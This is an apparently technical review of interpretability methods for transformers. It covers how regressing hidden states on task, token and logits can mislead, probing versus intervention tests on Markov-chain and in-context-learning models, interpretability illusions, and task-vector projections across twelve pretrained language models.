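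Including g removes the bias by restricting the comparison. Let z̃ be the part of z that remains after subtracting its best linear prediction from g. Since z̃ is uncorrelated with g and ε,

Cov(z̃, h) = β Cov(z̃, z) = β Var(z̃),

and so β = Cov(z̃, h)/Var(z̃). As the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem states, the coefficient depends only on this remaining variation, which is a fraction 1 − R² of the total, where R² comes from regressing the task on the other predictors.

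The reported overlap between task and token is 0.028, so controlling for the token leaves about 97 per cent of the task's variation. Omitting the token can still distort the task estimate in the early layers, where the token's effect is much larger than the task's. If a hidden state held only the current token, the task would still have a marginal R² of very roughly 1 to 3 per cent, because the three chains produce the tokens with different frequencies. (This assumes that the token encodings point in unrelated directions, and the range covers either way of computing the published overlap.) The task's unique share at layer 0 is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so a regression on task alone could overstate it by a factor of ten.

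Whether to call this a bias depends on the question. Changing the transition matrix changes which tokens occur, which in turn changes the hidden state. A regression on task alone includes that path in the task's total effect. An analyst who wants to know what the model has inferred about the task should hold the current token fixed, because the task affects the hidden state through token frequencies even in a model that infers nothing.

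The overlaps with the logits are larger, at 0.36 for the task and 0.35 for the token, so removing the logits alone leaves 64 per cent of the task's variation and 65 per cent of the token's. But the task's coefficient in the full regression depends on what remains after removing both the token and the logits, which Yan and colleagues do not report. The placebo calculation suggests a rough value. Removing the five token dimensions leaves 12 of the 17 dimensions of variation among cells. Six random columns would cover half of those 12 and so, on average, explain half of the variation in the task, noticeably more than the pairwise figure of 0.36.

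Losing half of the variation multiplies the standard error by about 1.4, which is harmless with 8,192 sequences. The larger problem is interpreting the task coefficient, which now describes the difference between prompts that have different tasks but the same current token and the same logits. A well-trained model almost never produces such a pair late in the context, because different matrices give different predictions after the same token. The regression therefore has to estimate this difference by linear extrapolation.

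The risk of omitted-variable bias does not justify adding the logits as a predictor. The derivation of that bias assumed that ε, everything else that affects the hidden state, is uncorrelated with the added predictor. The logits violate this assumption because the model computes them from the hidden state, so anything that affects the state can affect them too.

### Controlling for a consequence of the hidden state

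Consider a single coordinate h and a single logit ℓ:

h = z + e
ℓ = h + u.

Here e is everything besides the task that affects the coordinate, and u is what the later layers add. z, e and u are independent, and e and u have equal variances. Changing the task by one unit changes h by one unit, and a regression of h on z correctly gives a coefficient of 1.

Now add ℓ as a predictor. Subtracting half of ℓ from h gives

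h − ℓ/2 = z/2 + (e − u)/2.

The last term is uncorrelated with z, and also with ℓ because e and u have equal variances. It is therefore the least-squares residual, and the task and the logit each have a coefficient of 0.5. The task's coefficient has halved, although the task's effect on the hidden state is the same.

If two prompts have the same logit but their values of z differ by 2, e + u must be 2 lower in the prompt with the higher z. On average, e accounts for half of that difference, so the two values of h differ by only 1. The task and the other influences are independent overall but negatively related among prompts with equal logits. Weichwald and colleagues give the general rule that two independent causes of a common effect become dependent once the analyst conditions on that effect or on anything that results from it.

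If e has variance 1 and u has variance v, the task's coefficient is v/(1 + v), and its partial R² is its marginal R² multiplied by the same factor. The table is for a task with variance 4, which explains 80 per cent of the variance of h on its own.

| Variance of u | Task coefficient | Task, partial R² | Task's unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit not included | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
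| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The task has the same effect on the hidden state in every row of the table. Only the later additions differ, and they should shrink with depth because fewer layers remain between the hidden state and the output. For this reason alone, the partial R² in the table falls from 0.72 to 0.40. In the Markov-chain experiment, it falls from about 0.70 at layer 3 to 0.42 at layer 5. The two declines are similar only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen for the table, but the table shows that partial R² can fall this much without the task component weakening.

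A stronger task effect can have a smaller unique share. With equal noise variances, raising the task variance from 1 to 4 raises the marginal R² from 0.50 to 0.80 but lowers the unique share from 8.3 to 6.7 per cent, because the logit alone then predicts more of the hidden state.

In the late layers of the real model, the interaction takes the place of the random noise e, so the distortion differs in size from the one in the toy example. The published figures are not enough to correct for it.

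The distortion is most severe in the last layer, where something more definite follows from the algebra. Treat the logits there as linear in the hidden state and write ℓ = Uh. If we apply U to both sides of the regression equation, the outcome becomes the logits, apart from a position mean that hardly changes so late in the context, and the task coefficients become U W_task. But the logits are also among the predictors. They predict themselves perfectly, which leaves nothing for the task, so

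U W_task = 0.

The task coefficients at the last layer therefore lie entirely in directions that have no effect on the logits. So does the task's unique share of about 5 per cent, because the logits already account for every direction that affects the output. Many transformers rescale the hidden state just before the unembedding. In those models the logits are not exactly linear in the hidden state, so these statements hold only approximately.

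The task affects this model's output, because the correct prediction differs between the matrices, but the regression attributes that effect to the logits. The last-layer task weights capture the one part of the task's effect that cannot change the prediction, so an analyst would be wrong to take them for the feature that drives it.

With the logits included, the task's partial R² is a descriptive measure of how much the task label improves a linear prediction of the hidden state that already uses the current token and the model's output. A high value at layer 2 or 3 shows that the state contains task information that cannot be recovered linearly from the output. A low value at layer 5 is compatible with a large task effect, a small one or none, which is another reason to leave the logits out when measuring that effect.

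### Using the correct prediction instead

Replacing the logits with the true log-probabilities avoids this distortion. Fluctuations in the hidden state cannot affect these true values, so conditioning on those values does not create the dependence described above.

The true log-probabilities account for some of the same variance as the task and token indicators. In the dice experiment, they vary in the same two dimensions as the task indicators, so least squares has no unique solution. In the Markov-chain experiment the solution is unique, but the task coefficient compares tasks at equal predictions, and the transition matrices never give two tasks the same prediction.

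Both problems disappear if we first regress the true log-probabilities on task and token and enter only the residuals in the model. The residuals are uncorrelated with the task and token indicators, so adding them leaves those coefficients unchanged. In the earlier two-by-two example, adding the score reduced the difference between the tasks from 5 to 4. If we add the residual of the score instead, the difference returns to 5 and the score keeps its coefficient of 2. The fitted values are the same in both versions, but the second assigns the shared variance to the factors that the experimenter controls.

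The gain in R² from these residuals measures how much of the interaction follows the correct prediction. Using residuals of the model's own logits would also leave the task coefficients unchanged, but the gain at the last layer would be partly circular. Where the model's prediction is wrong, the true distribution does not represent what the model was about to output. It still suits the Markov-chain experiment because the model had ample data to learn the three matrices.

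### Information that is present but unused

If the first example had a third coordinate, h3 = z, and every later weight on it were zero, a probe would decode the task from h3 perfectly and the encoding coefficient would be 1. Because the tasks are random, that coefficient would be a causal effect of the task on h3, but deleting h3 would not change the output.

Such leftovers are plausible in a transformer, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property from the hidden states. Elazar and colleagues, also in 2021, measured how removing properties from hidden states affected predictions, and found that how well a probe recovered a property did not indicate how much the model depended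 on it. Belinkov's 2022 review of probing treated this gap between what a probe can extract and what the model uses as a central limitation of the method.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model a bracket-matching task that requires tracking how many brackets are open. Linear probes recovered this number from the hidden states with 82.0 per cent accuracy, but the model's accuracy on the task was 0.0 per cent. They conclude that the model encodes the structure it needs but fails to use it when producing an answer.

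The contrast probably overstates the case. The researchers corrupted the worked solutions by inserting wrong depths, so the solutions appear to state the number of open brackets at each step. The probe may therefore have recovered a number the model had just read, which is much easier than computing it. The model could also have scored zero because it failed at another stage, such as choosing the closing brackets from a correct count. The result still supports the narrower point that a probe can be highly accurate even when the model fails the task completely.

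The same study found that success on a task doesn't prove that a model uses the reasoning steps it is given, either. Gemma 2 answered 99.0 per cent of a set of logic problems correctly when given the steps. Corrupting a step should have reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, but increased it by 52.5 per cent on average. The same kind of corruption reduced Llama 3.1's preference by 84.3 per cent, a difference between the models that only the corruption experiment revealed.

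Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature a transformer passes through a linear readout must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. This does not establish that the model uses every feature a linear probe can decode. The proof assumes that a linear part of the model reads the feature, and it does not show that this holds for every linearly decodable feature. Their own experiment with division modulo 97 contains counterexamples. The nonlinear output stage did not need a linearly readable answer, yet under some random seeds a linear probe could read the answer from the transformer's representations.

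Much of the criticism of probing applies less to a controlled experiment. In natural text, a probe for one property may be detecting another that tends to occur with it. In the Markov-chain experiment, only the transition matrix differs systematically between the groups of sequences, and the researchers assigned it at random. A difference between the task means is therefore an effect of the task. The regression on task and token estimates that effect with the current token held fixed, and the objection that correlation is not causation does not apply to this step.

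The model's accurate predictions show that it uses information about the task somewhere, but not that its output depends on the task component at a particular layer and position. Other positions in the same sequence also carry evidence about the matrix, and later attention layers could collect it from there. The component measured at one position might be the source of the prediction, a redundant copy or a by-product.

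To decide between these possibilities, the experimenter has to control the hidden state itself. Haufe and colleagues point out that in optogenetics, where researchers switch neurons on or off with light and observe the resulting behaviour, neural activity becomes the known factor and behaviour becomes the outcome. In a language model, the corresponding experiment is to set the task component of a hidden state to a chosen value and record how the predicted probabilities change.

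## Testing by intervention whether the task component is used

Yan and colleagues intervened on their small transformers in two ways. In a replacement test, they inserted a task component they chose and checked whether the output followed it. In a removal test, they subtracted the component and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

### Replacing the task component

In the Markov-chain experiment, the replacement test edits the hidden states after layer 3.

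1. Run the model on a sequence up to that layer and subtract the position mean from the hidden state.
2. Split the result into the part that lies in the plane of the task vectors and the part at right angles to it.
3. Discard the part in the plane. In its place, insert a mixture of the three task vectors, with random nonnegative weights that sum to one.
4. Add the position mean back and run the remaining layers.
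5. Compare the output probabilities with the prediction that the chosen weights dictate.

Writing α*(k) for the chosen weights, the edited hidden state is

μ(t) + Σ α*(k) θ(k) + (I − P)(h(t) − μ(t)),

where I is the identity matrix and P projects a vector onto the task plane. If Θ has the task vectors as its columns, then P = Θ(ΘᵀΘ)⁺Θᵀ. The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse. The ordinary inverse does not exist here because the task vectors sum to zero.

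Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates, the task vectors are (2, 0, 0), (−1, 1.73, 0) and (−1, −1.73, 0), and the third coordinate encodes the token. A centred state of (1.9, 0.1, 5) lies close to the first task vector. Replacing its first two coordinates with those of the weighted sum of the task vectors, using weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, gives (−0.4, 0.35, 5). If token b follows the current token with probability 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 under the three matrices, the target probability for b is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.23. The unedited model would give b a probability of about 0.6.

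The distance between output and target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The edit lowered it from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice. For linear regression, where the output is a number, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

The formula gives each position its own weights. This matters because later attention layers can read other positions. If every position received the same mixture, the output might follow that mixture even if the model did not use the component at the position where it makes the prediction.

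Some of the remaining error may come from the edit itself. The projection discards any part of the token encoding that lies in the task plane. Late in the context, an experimenter could avoid this by subtracting only the true task's vector. The edit also doesn't change anything outside the plane, including part of the interaction, which still reflects the original task.

### What the controls rule out

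Yan and colleagues ran several variants of the test on the Markov-chain model, all at layer 3.

| Inserted in place of the task component | Divergence from target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited model) | 0.233 |
| Mixture of random vectors | 0.223 |
| Mixture with all three tasks relabelled | 0.198 |
| Mixture with two tasks swapped | 0.143 |
| Mixture rotated by 60° in the plane | 0.112 |
| Vector of the single likeliest task | 0.092 |
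| Mixture rotated by 30° in the plane | 0.075 |
| Correct mixture | 0.062 |

Disturbing the model might flatten its predictions and so bring them closer to the targets, which are averages over three matrices. But random vectors with the same lengths as the task vectors lowered the divergence by only about 0.01, so an arbitrary disturbance of this size is not enough to bring the predictions much closer. However, a random plane barely overlaps with the task plane, so this control leaves the original task component almost intact and does not test the effect of erasing it.

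The swapped, relabelled and rotated versions do erase it. They span the same plane as the correct vectors but put the corners of the triangle in the wrong places. If the later layers responded only to the plane, they should all have worked equally well. Instead, the divergence rose with the misalignment, averaging 0.143 over twelve random rotations. The individual task vectors therefore matter, as well as the plane they span.

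The paper overstates the result when it describes the wrong assignments as failing to steer. Swapping two tasks still lowered the divergence by 0.090, more than half of the 0.171 reduction from the correct vectors. This is probably because the unedited model is confident of one task while the typical target is a blend, so almost any blend is closer to the target than the unedited output is.

The steered models can be compared with a baseline that always predicts the equal mixture, which is the centre of the triangle of weights. For weights drawn uniformly from the triangle, the average squared distance to the centre is one fifth of the average squared distance to a corner. If the divergence is roughly proportional to squared distance, the baseline would give about 0.047 for the Markov chains and 0.022 for the dice, slightly better than the steered models. In linear regression the proportionality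 is exact, so if the unedited model predicts from the true task alone, the baseline would have an error of 2.8/√5 = 1.25, not much worse than the measured 1.1.

The average improvement alone cannot show that the output follows the chosen weights. The swapped and relabelled versions are better evidence, because their mixtures are spread around the centre like the correct ones and differ only in which task receives which weight. Yan and colleagues also mapped the error across the triangle and found it low throughout, including near the corners, where a fixed blend would do badly. Inserting equal weights every time would still be a useful control and easy to add.

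Another possibility is that the later layers use only the most likely task. Inserting only that task's vector gave 0.092, achieving 82 per cent of the improvement from the correct mixture. The evidence for blending from this test is therefore the smaller, remaining improvement from 0.092 to 0.062. In a second comparison that supports blending, Yan and colleagues calculated the ideal prediction for the most likely task from the true matrices, without running the model. That prediction was close to the target near the corners of the triangle but far off in the middle, where the steered model remained accurate.

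### Removing the task component

For the removal test, Yan and colleagues used models trained on more tasks. Ninety percent of the training sequences came from three main tasks, and the rest came from a pool of rare ones. With enough rare tasks in the pool, a model also learns to predict sequences generated from a matrix it never saw in training. The ideal way to predict these sequences is to count transitions in the context. If token b has followed token a in 4 cases out of 10, the best estimate of its probability, given how the researchers drew the matrices, is (4 + 1)/(10 + 6) = 0.31.

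The test replaces the hidden state h(t) with

h(t) − γ P h(t).

With γ = 1, this edit deletes the task component and leaves the state at the centre of the triangle, where the three tasks have equal weight. Yan and colleagues used larger values: 1.5 for the dice, 2 for linear regression and 2.5 for the Markov chains. At 2.5, a task component of θ(1) becomes −1.5 θ(1), which gives the true task a weight of −2/3 and each of the others a weight of 5/6. These larger values push the model towards the wrong tasks, so "removal" describes the edit only loosely.

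They then used optimization on held-out data from the rare tasks to find directions that are orthogonal to the task plane and matter for unfamiliar tasks, and subtracted them in the same way. The table gives the increase in loss as a percentage of the total benefit the model gets from its context. At 100 per cent the benefit is gone, and above that the model predicts worse than it would without context.

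| | Task plane, main tasks | Task plane, new tasks | Optimized directions, main tasks | Optimized directions, new tasks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, layers 1–4 | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains, layers 2–4 | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Regression, layers 9–12 | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

Subtracting the task plane hurts the main tasks more than the new ones, while the optimized directions remove most of the benefit for new tasks and barely affect the main ones. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It rules out the possibility that the main tasks are simply more fragile, which could have explained the first result alone.

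The random directions match the optimized ones in number and are also orthogonal to the task plane. Their small effect shows that the damage depends on which directions the experimenter subtracts. This is a fairly weak control, though, because random directions usually capture little of the hidden state's variance, so subtracting them changes the state less. Random directions that capture as much variance as the optimized ones would be a stricter control.

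Subtracting twice the task component harms regression less than expected. Deleting the component once should return the model to roughly where it starts, with no evidence about the task, and so remove about 100 per cent of the improvement it gains from context. Subtracting twice the component should remove more, but it removed 83.6 per cent. Some information about the main tasks probably reaches the output by another route. One candidate is the model's ability to estimate an unfamiliar task from the context, which could work for familiar tasks too.

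Some of the paper's layer-by-layer figures disagree with these averages. For the Markov chains, the appendix reports that subtracting the task plane damages new tasks by 0 to 1 per cent in each of layers 2 to 4, so the average cannot be 13.1 per cent. For regression, the appendix gives 130 to 175 per cent for the optimized directions in layers 9 to 12, while the table gives 85.4 per cent. Both sets of figures show the same dissociation, but its exact size is uncertain.

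The separation breaks down at the end of the network. At layer 5 of the Markov-chain model, subtracting the optimized directions degrades performance by about 113 per cent on the main tasks and only 63 to 66 per cent on new tasks. In the dice model, the degradation on the main tasks jumps to about 80 per cent there. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the upcoming prediction, which the last layers must represent whatever the task is. This explanation fits the regression results for those layers.

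### Replacing hidden states in Llama

Yan and colleagues did not intervene on pretrained models. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, intervened on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and got an apparently opposite result. They used eight tasks, such as capitalizing a word, repeating it or counting its letters, and gave the model five demonstrations of one task. They then replaced the whole hidden state at one position with an average from ten prompts of a different task. The model never switched to the inserted task at any layer.

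A decoding probe identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy at the last token of the demonstrations from layer 4 onwards, and with at most 83 per cent accuracy at the first token of the query. Replacement failed at both positions. Cheng and Zhang conclude that probing accuracy "completely fails to predict causal importance".

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The last token of a demonstration is part of an answer, such as a capitalized word or a digit, so a probe could distinguish many of the tasks by the token's form alone. The test also appears to leave out the final token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state at that position, and their models usually switched to the inserted task.

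The null result at the last demonstration token arises because the model can still infer the task from the other four demonstrations. Even setting that token's hidden state to zero at layer 14, or replacing it with random numbers, left accuracy at 100 per cent.

Replacing all the demonstration tokens at once worked much better. At layer 8, inserting states from the capitalization task into a word-repetition prompt made the model capitalize in 96 per cent of 50 trials. Replacing only the tokens of the answers was enough for 94 per cent, while replacing only the tokens of the inputs achieved nothing. The effect depended heavily on depth:

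| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to inserted task (%) | 5 | 15 | 96 | 60 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Changing the demonstrations at layer 16 has little effect, presumably because the later tokens already carry the relevant information from them by then. An experiment limited to that layer would therefore have detected almost no effect.

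The 96 per cent comes from one favourable pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7 per cent over all 56 ordered pairs, and their published matrix, with ten trials per pair, averages about 12 per cent. Only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. The favourable pair gave 90 per cent in a Qwen model, 60 per cent in a smaller Llama and 40 per cent in a Gemma model, again with ten trials each.

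Transfer also depended on the form of the answer. Hidden states from the plain capitalization task did not transfer to a version that adds a full stop. Cheng and Zhang infer that the demonstrations encode a template for the output instead of an abstract rule. Since the intervention replaces entire states, it carries over the rule, the format and everything else the source prompts share, so the result does not show which of these blocked the transfer. Replacing only the component along the task vectors, as in the Markov-chain experiment, would be more specific.

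### How demonstrations combine

A single demonstration may have so little influence because the model adds up evidence from all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this mainly in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the relevant attention heads at the final token. Next they blocked attention so that the final token could read only one demonstration and the query, which gave a partial function vector for that demonstration. Finally, they fitted

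function vector ≈ w(1) v(1) + … + w(n) v(n)

by ordinary least squares, where v(i) is the partial vector for demonstration i. Each position in the prompt has one weight, which is the same for every prompt in a batch.

This is also an encoding regression, but its predictors are vectors from other runs of the model instead of labels. The average R² was at least 0.875, and the average cosine between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925. Wang and colleagues then inserted the fitted vectors into prompts without demonstrations, and these vectors recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vectors gave. The test is lenient about vector length, because the researchers tried a range of layers and scaling factors for each kind of vector and kept the best result, so a fitted vector of the wrong length could still score well.

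If a prompt has five demonstrations with similar weights, replacing one changes about a fifth of the sum. The original task still dominates, which would explain the null result in Llama.

The weights are not always similar, because the model can attend more to informative demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some demonstrations fit two rules and others fit only one. In ten-demonstration prompts for one such task, the demonstrations that fit only one rule received 32 per cent of the attention when the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations, and 61 per cent when they allowed it.

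Reading earlier demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing the final token's attention weights, which depend on queries and keys, or the content it collects, which depends on values. Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from one run and the values from another, which gave four combinations according to whether each part reflected earlier demonstrations. Suppose the accuracy is 0.40 if neither part does, 0.60 if only the queries and keys do, 0.45 if only the values do, and 0.75 if both do. The queries and keys add 0.20 without the updated values and 0.30 with them, for an average of 0.25. The values add 0.05 without the updated queries and keys and 0.15 with them, for an average of 0.10.

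These averages are Shapley values, so they sum to the total gain, 0.35 in the example, whether or not the two effects are independent. The effects in the example are not independent, because combining them adds an extra 0.10, which the method splits equally between them. In the real measurements, queries and keys usually contributed more than values, and their contribution was more consistently positive. Reading earlier demonstrations therefore helps mainly by directing attention to the useful ones.

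### How signals combine across layers

Results differ for instructions written in plain words. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) copied the hidden state at the last token of an instruction into a prompt that contained only the query and a filler token. They did this at one layer or at two layers together in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and recorded how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens.

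Copying certain pairs of layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call superadditivity. In the 1-billion-parameter model, copying layers 3 and 7 together was among the best combinations for deciding whether an animal can fly, although copying either layer alone helped much less. A linear probe could still identify the task from these hidden states with over 98 per cent accuracy.

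The size of the effect is hard to judge. The researchers ran their significance test on the ten strongest combinations for each task, which favours pairs that happen to work well together. Their main measure, one divided by the answer's rank, can also be superadditive when the changes in the logits are additive. Suppose an answer starts at rank 100, and either layer alone lifts it to rank 10, but the two together lift it to rank 1. Each layer alone raises the measure by 0.09, and the two together raise it by 0.99. However, the researchers also reported a similar pattern in the logits themselves, where this objection does not apply.

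Superadditive effects can occur even when the hidden state is additive. In the construction from Yan and colleagues' proof, for example, a unit that requires both its task and its token has no effect if an experimenter supplies only one of them.

A component may appear useless when the experimenter intervenes on it alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that this can lead researchers to undervalue a cause whose effect depends on another component. A null result at one layer or position is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Testing pairs or larger groups helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

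### When a positive result misleads

An edit can reduce a model's accuracy simply by producing a hidden state that never occurs in normal use. This probably happened in Cheng and Zhang's experiments. Adding strong noise to the hidden state of the query's first token reduced accuracy by at least 53 per cent at every layer up to 14, but replacing that state at layer 14 with an average from another task left accuracy at 93 per cent. Both edits destroy most of the state's information about its own prompt, so the loss of that information alone cannot explain why the noise reduced accuracy.

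The replacement test on Markov chains is least likely to create an unnatural hidden state at the corners of the triangle. If the hidden state is additive, inserting another task's vector there gives almost the same state as a sequence from that task ending in the same token. Mixtures also occur naturally, but early in the context, so a mixture inserted late sits alongside other parts of the hidden state that reflect a settled task. The removal test is the most likely to create an unnatural state, because its negative weights of −2/3 lie far outside the triangle. Repeating it with γ = 1 would show how much of the damage comes from losing the task component and how much from reversing it.

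Sometimes an output matches the target for an unrelated reason. Cheng and Zhang inserted capitalization states into prompts about doubling numbers and got a transfer score of 100 per cent. But capitalizing a numeral leaves it unchanged, so a model that copied its input would also have scored 100 per cent.

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a subtler problem, in which an edit activates a direction that the model never normally uses. For example, a network might turn an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and compute its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also equals x but doesn't affect the output. The second coordinate is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

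Now edit the hidden state along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0), giving it the value it would have for another input y. This adds (y − x)/2 to each of the first two coordinates. The output becomes

2 × (y − x)/2 + x = y.

The edit fully controls the output, as though the diagonal direction carried the input, but the model uses neither of that direction's two coordinates. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition also covers explanations most researchers would find acceptable, and that the illusions reported in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is about when the effect should count against an explanation, not about the arithmetic.

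Task vectors are relatively safe from this problem because they are differences between class means. A dormant coordinate has the same mean under every task, so it cancels out. In the example, the difference between two inputs points along (1, 0, 1), and editing the state along that direction gives exactly the state the other input would produce.

The directions that Yan and colleagues subtracted to disrupt new tasks lack this protection, because they were found by optimizing their effect on the output. In the example, subtracting the diagonal component turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to zero, just as it would if x were removed. Yan and colleagues show that their optimized directions encode statistics of the context, but the diagonal direction also encodes x, through its first coordinate.

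Editing a larger subspace can expose the problem. If the experimenter replaces the first two coordinates with the values they take for input y, the state becomes (y, 0, x) and the output stays at x. A direction that carries the information would keep its effect when the edit expands to a larger subspace containing it, provided that all the inserted values come from real runs of the model.

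## Applying the decomposition to pretrained language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the regression on task, token and logits to a pretrained language model. Yan and colleagues fitted it only to the Markov-chain model. For pretrained models, they used a simpler calculation, projecting hidden states onto task vectors and measuring how much of the variation the projection captured.

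### What is missing outside synthetic data

In the Markov-chain experiment, the analyst knows all three tasks and can compute the exact posterior from the transition matrices. For a pretrained model, nobody has a full list of the possible tasks. An analyst who writes prompts that translate English words into French knows the intended task, but the model could also give some weight to translation in general or to copying the format of the last line. Without the full set of alternatives and their prior probabilities, the analyst can't compute an exact posterior to compare with the simplex coefficients.

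The interaction is also much harder to estimate. Three tasks and six tokens leave ten interaction vectors. With the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1, three tasks would leave more than 256,000 interaction vectors, and most tokens would occur too rarely under each task for a reliable mean. Yan and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason for not testing additivity directly in pretrained models, and they present their results there as a qualitative analogy.

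Hidden states also vary for many more reasons in natural text. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) attributes 19 to 38 per cent of the variance in hidden states for words in context to the word, 1 to 3 per cent to its grammatical class and 2 to 8 per cent to an interaction. The other 56 to 72 per cent depends on the word's context. In the Markov-chain model, task and token together left at most 7.1 per cent of the variance unexplained.

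A few studies separate additive effects from interactions in pretrained models. *As X, Do Y* (2026) compares four prompts for each pair of a persona and a task: one with neither, one with each alone and one with both. The interaction is the combined shift in the hidden state minus the sum of the two separate shifts. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) extends the analysis of variance to three concepts. Keeping only the overall mean and the three-way interaction could produce better answers than the unmodified model, so the interaction may matter most for the output. Both studies analyse factors that the experimenter controls and do not regress hidden states on the logits. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) similarly crosses facts with tasks and finds a significant interaction at every training checkpoint, but it measures this in the log-probability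 of the correct answer rather than in the hidden states.

### Projections onto task vectors in twelve models

Yan and colleagues took twelve word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including translation, antonyms, past tenses and the capitals of countries. Each prompt gave twenty demonstrations in the form "word: answer", followed by a query word and a colon. They recorded the hidden state at that last colon and averaged it over 100 prompts per task. For each hidden state h from 60 new prompts per task, they then found the closest point ĥ in the flat space that passes through the twelve task means. The fit is

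R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖²/‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean hidden state over all prompts. The value can be slightly negative because the flat space need not pass through h̄.

Apart from sampling error in the means, the projection R² is an upper limit on the task's marginal R². The projection fits separate coefficients to each hidden state, whereas a regression on task labels predicts the same mean for every prompt of a task. If a hidden state is 1.3 times its task vector, the projection fits it perfectly, but the regression leaves the extra 30 per cent as error. The projection also gives no partial R², because it has no terms for the query word or the logits.

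For each model, the table gives the highest R² across all layers and the relative depth of the layer where it occurs. The other R² values are for the same layer.

| Model | Peak R² | Depth | R², altered tasks | R², prose | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67 | 54% | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 68% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 71% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
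| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 61% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 53% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 56% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.56 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.63 | 53% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.57 | 47% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.51 | 42% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 41% | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.55 | 41% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |

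R² peaks at 0.51 to 0.70, between 41 and 71 per cent of the way through the network, then declines towards the output. As in the Markov-chain model, the task signal is clearest in the middle layers.

The task means could differ because each task has its own kind of query, such as verbs in the past-tense task and landmarks in the country task. To test this, the altered tasks keep the query words but change the rule, for example by asking for the first letter of an English word instead of its French translation, or for the usual answer spelled backwards. In every model except Gemma, R² for these prompts is at most 0.12, so the kind of query word probably accounts for only a small part of the fit.

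The coefficients also identify the task. In a test with five tasks, where chance accuracy is 20 per cent, the largest coefficient belonged to the correct task in 18 to 32 per cent of cases after one demonstration and in at least 97 per cent after four. After twenty demonstrations, it belonged to the correct task in every case for all twelve models, and the correct task's coefficient averaged 0.94 to 0.96. For the altered tasks, the largest coefficient was only 0.37 to 0.51.

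Yan and colleagues describe the scores after one demonstration as chance, but 0.32 is too high for that if the test included all 300 held-out prompts, because the standard error would be only about 0.023. The low scores are more puzzling, since a single pair such as "dog: chien" should be nearly enough to identify which of the five tasks it is. The model may need several pairs to build the representation. Alternatively, the task means may fit short prompts poorly because the means come from prompts with twenty demonstrations. A shift shared by all short prompts would favour the same task every time, which gives exactly chance accuracy. Centring the hidden states separately for each number of demonstrations would remove it.

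The accuracy figures for some models are also odd. Llama-3-8B has a median accuracy of 8 per cent after twenty demonstrations, although the task can be decoded perfectly from its hidden states. The model might encode tasks that it can't perform, but a scoring problem seems more likely for a model of this size. The score depends on the first token of the answer, and tokenizers differ in how they split words and spaces.

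Gemma-3-4B is the exception in the sweep. It has the highest accuracy and peak R², but its R² is also 0.41 for the altered tasks and 0.38 for ordinary prose that contains no task. Subtracting the prose baseline reduces its peak from 0.70 to 0.32, while the other models keep 0.47 to 0.79. Gemma's hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input. Yan and colleagues do not try to explain why, but they note that Gemma is the only multimodal model in the set.

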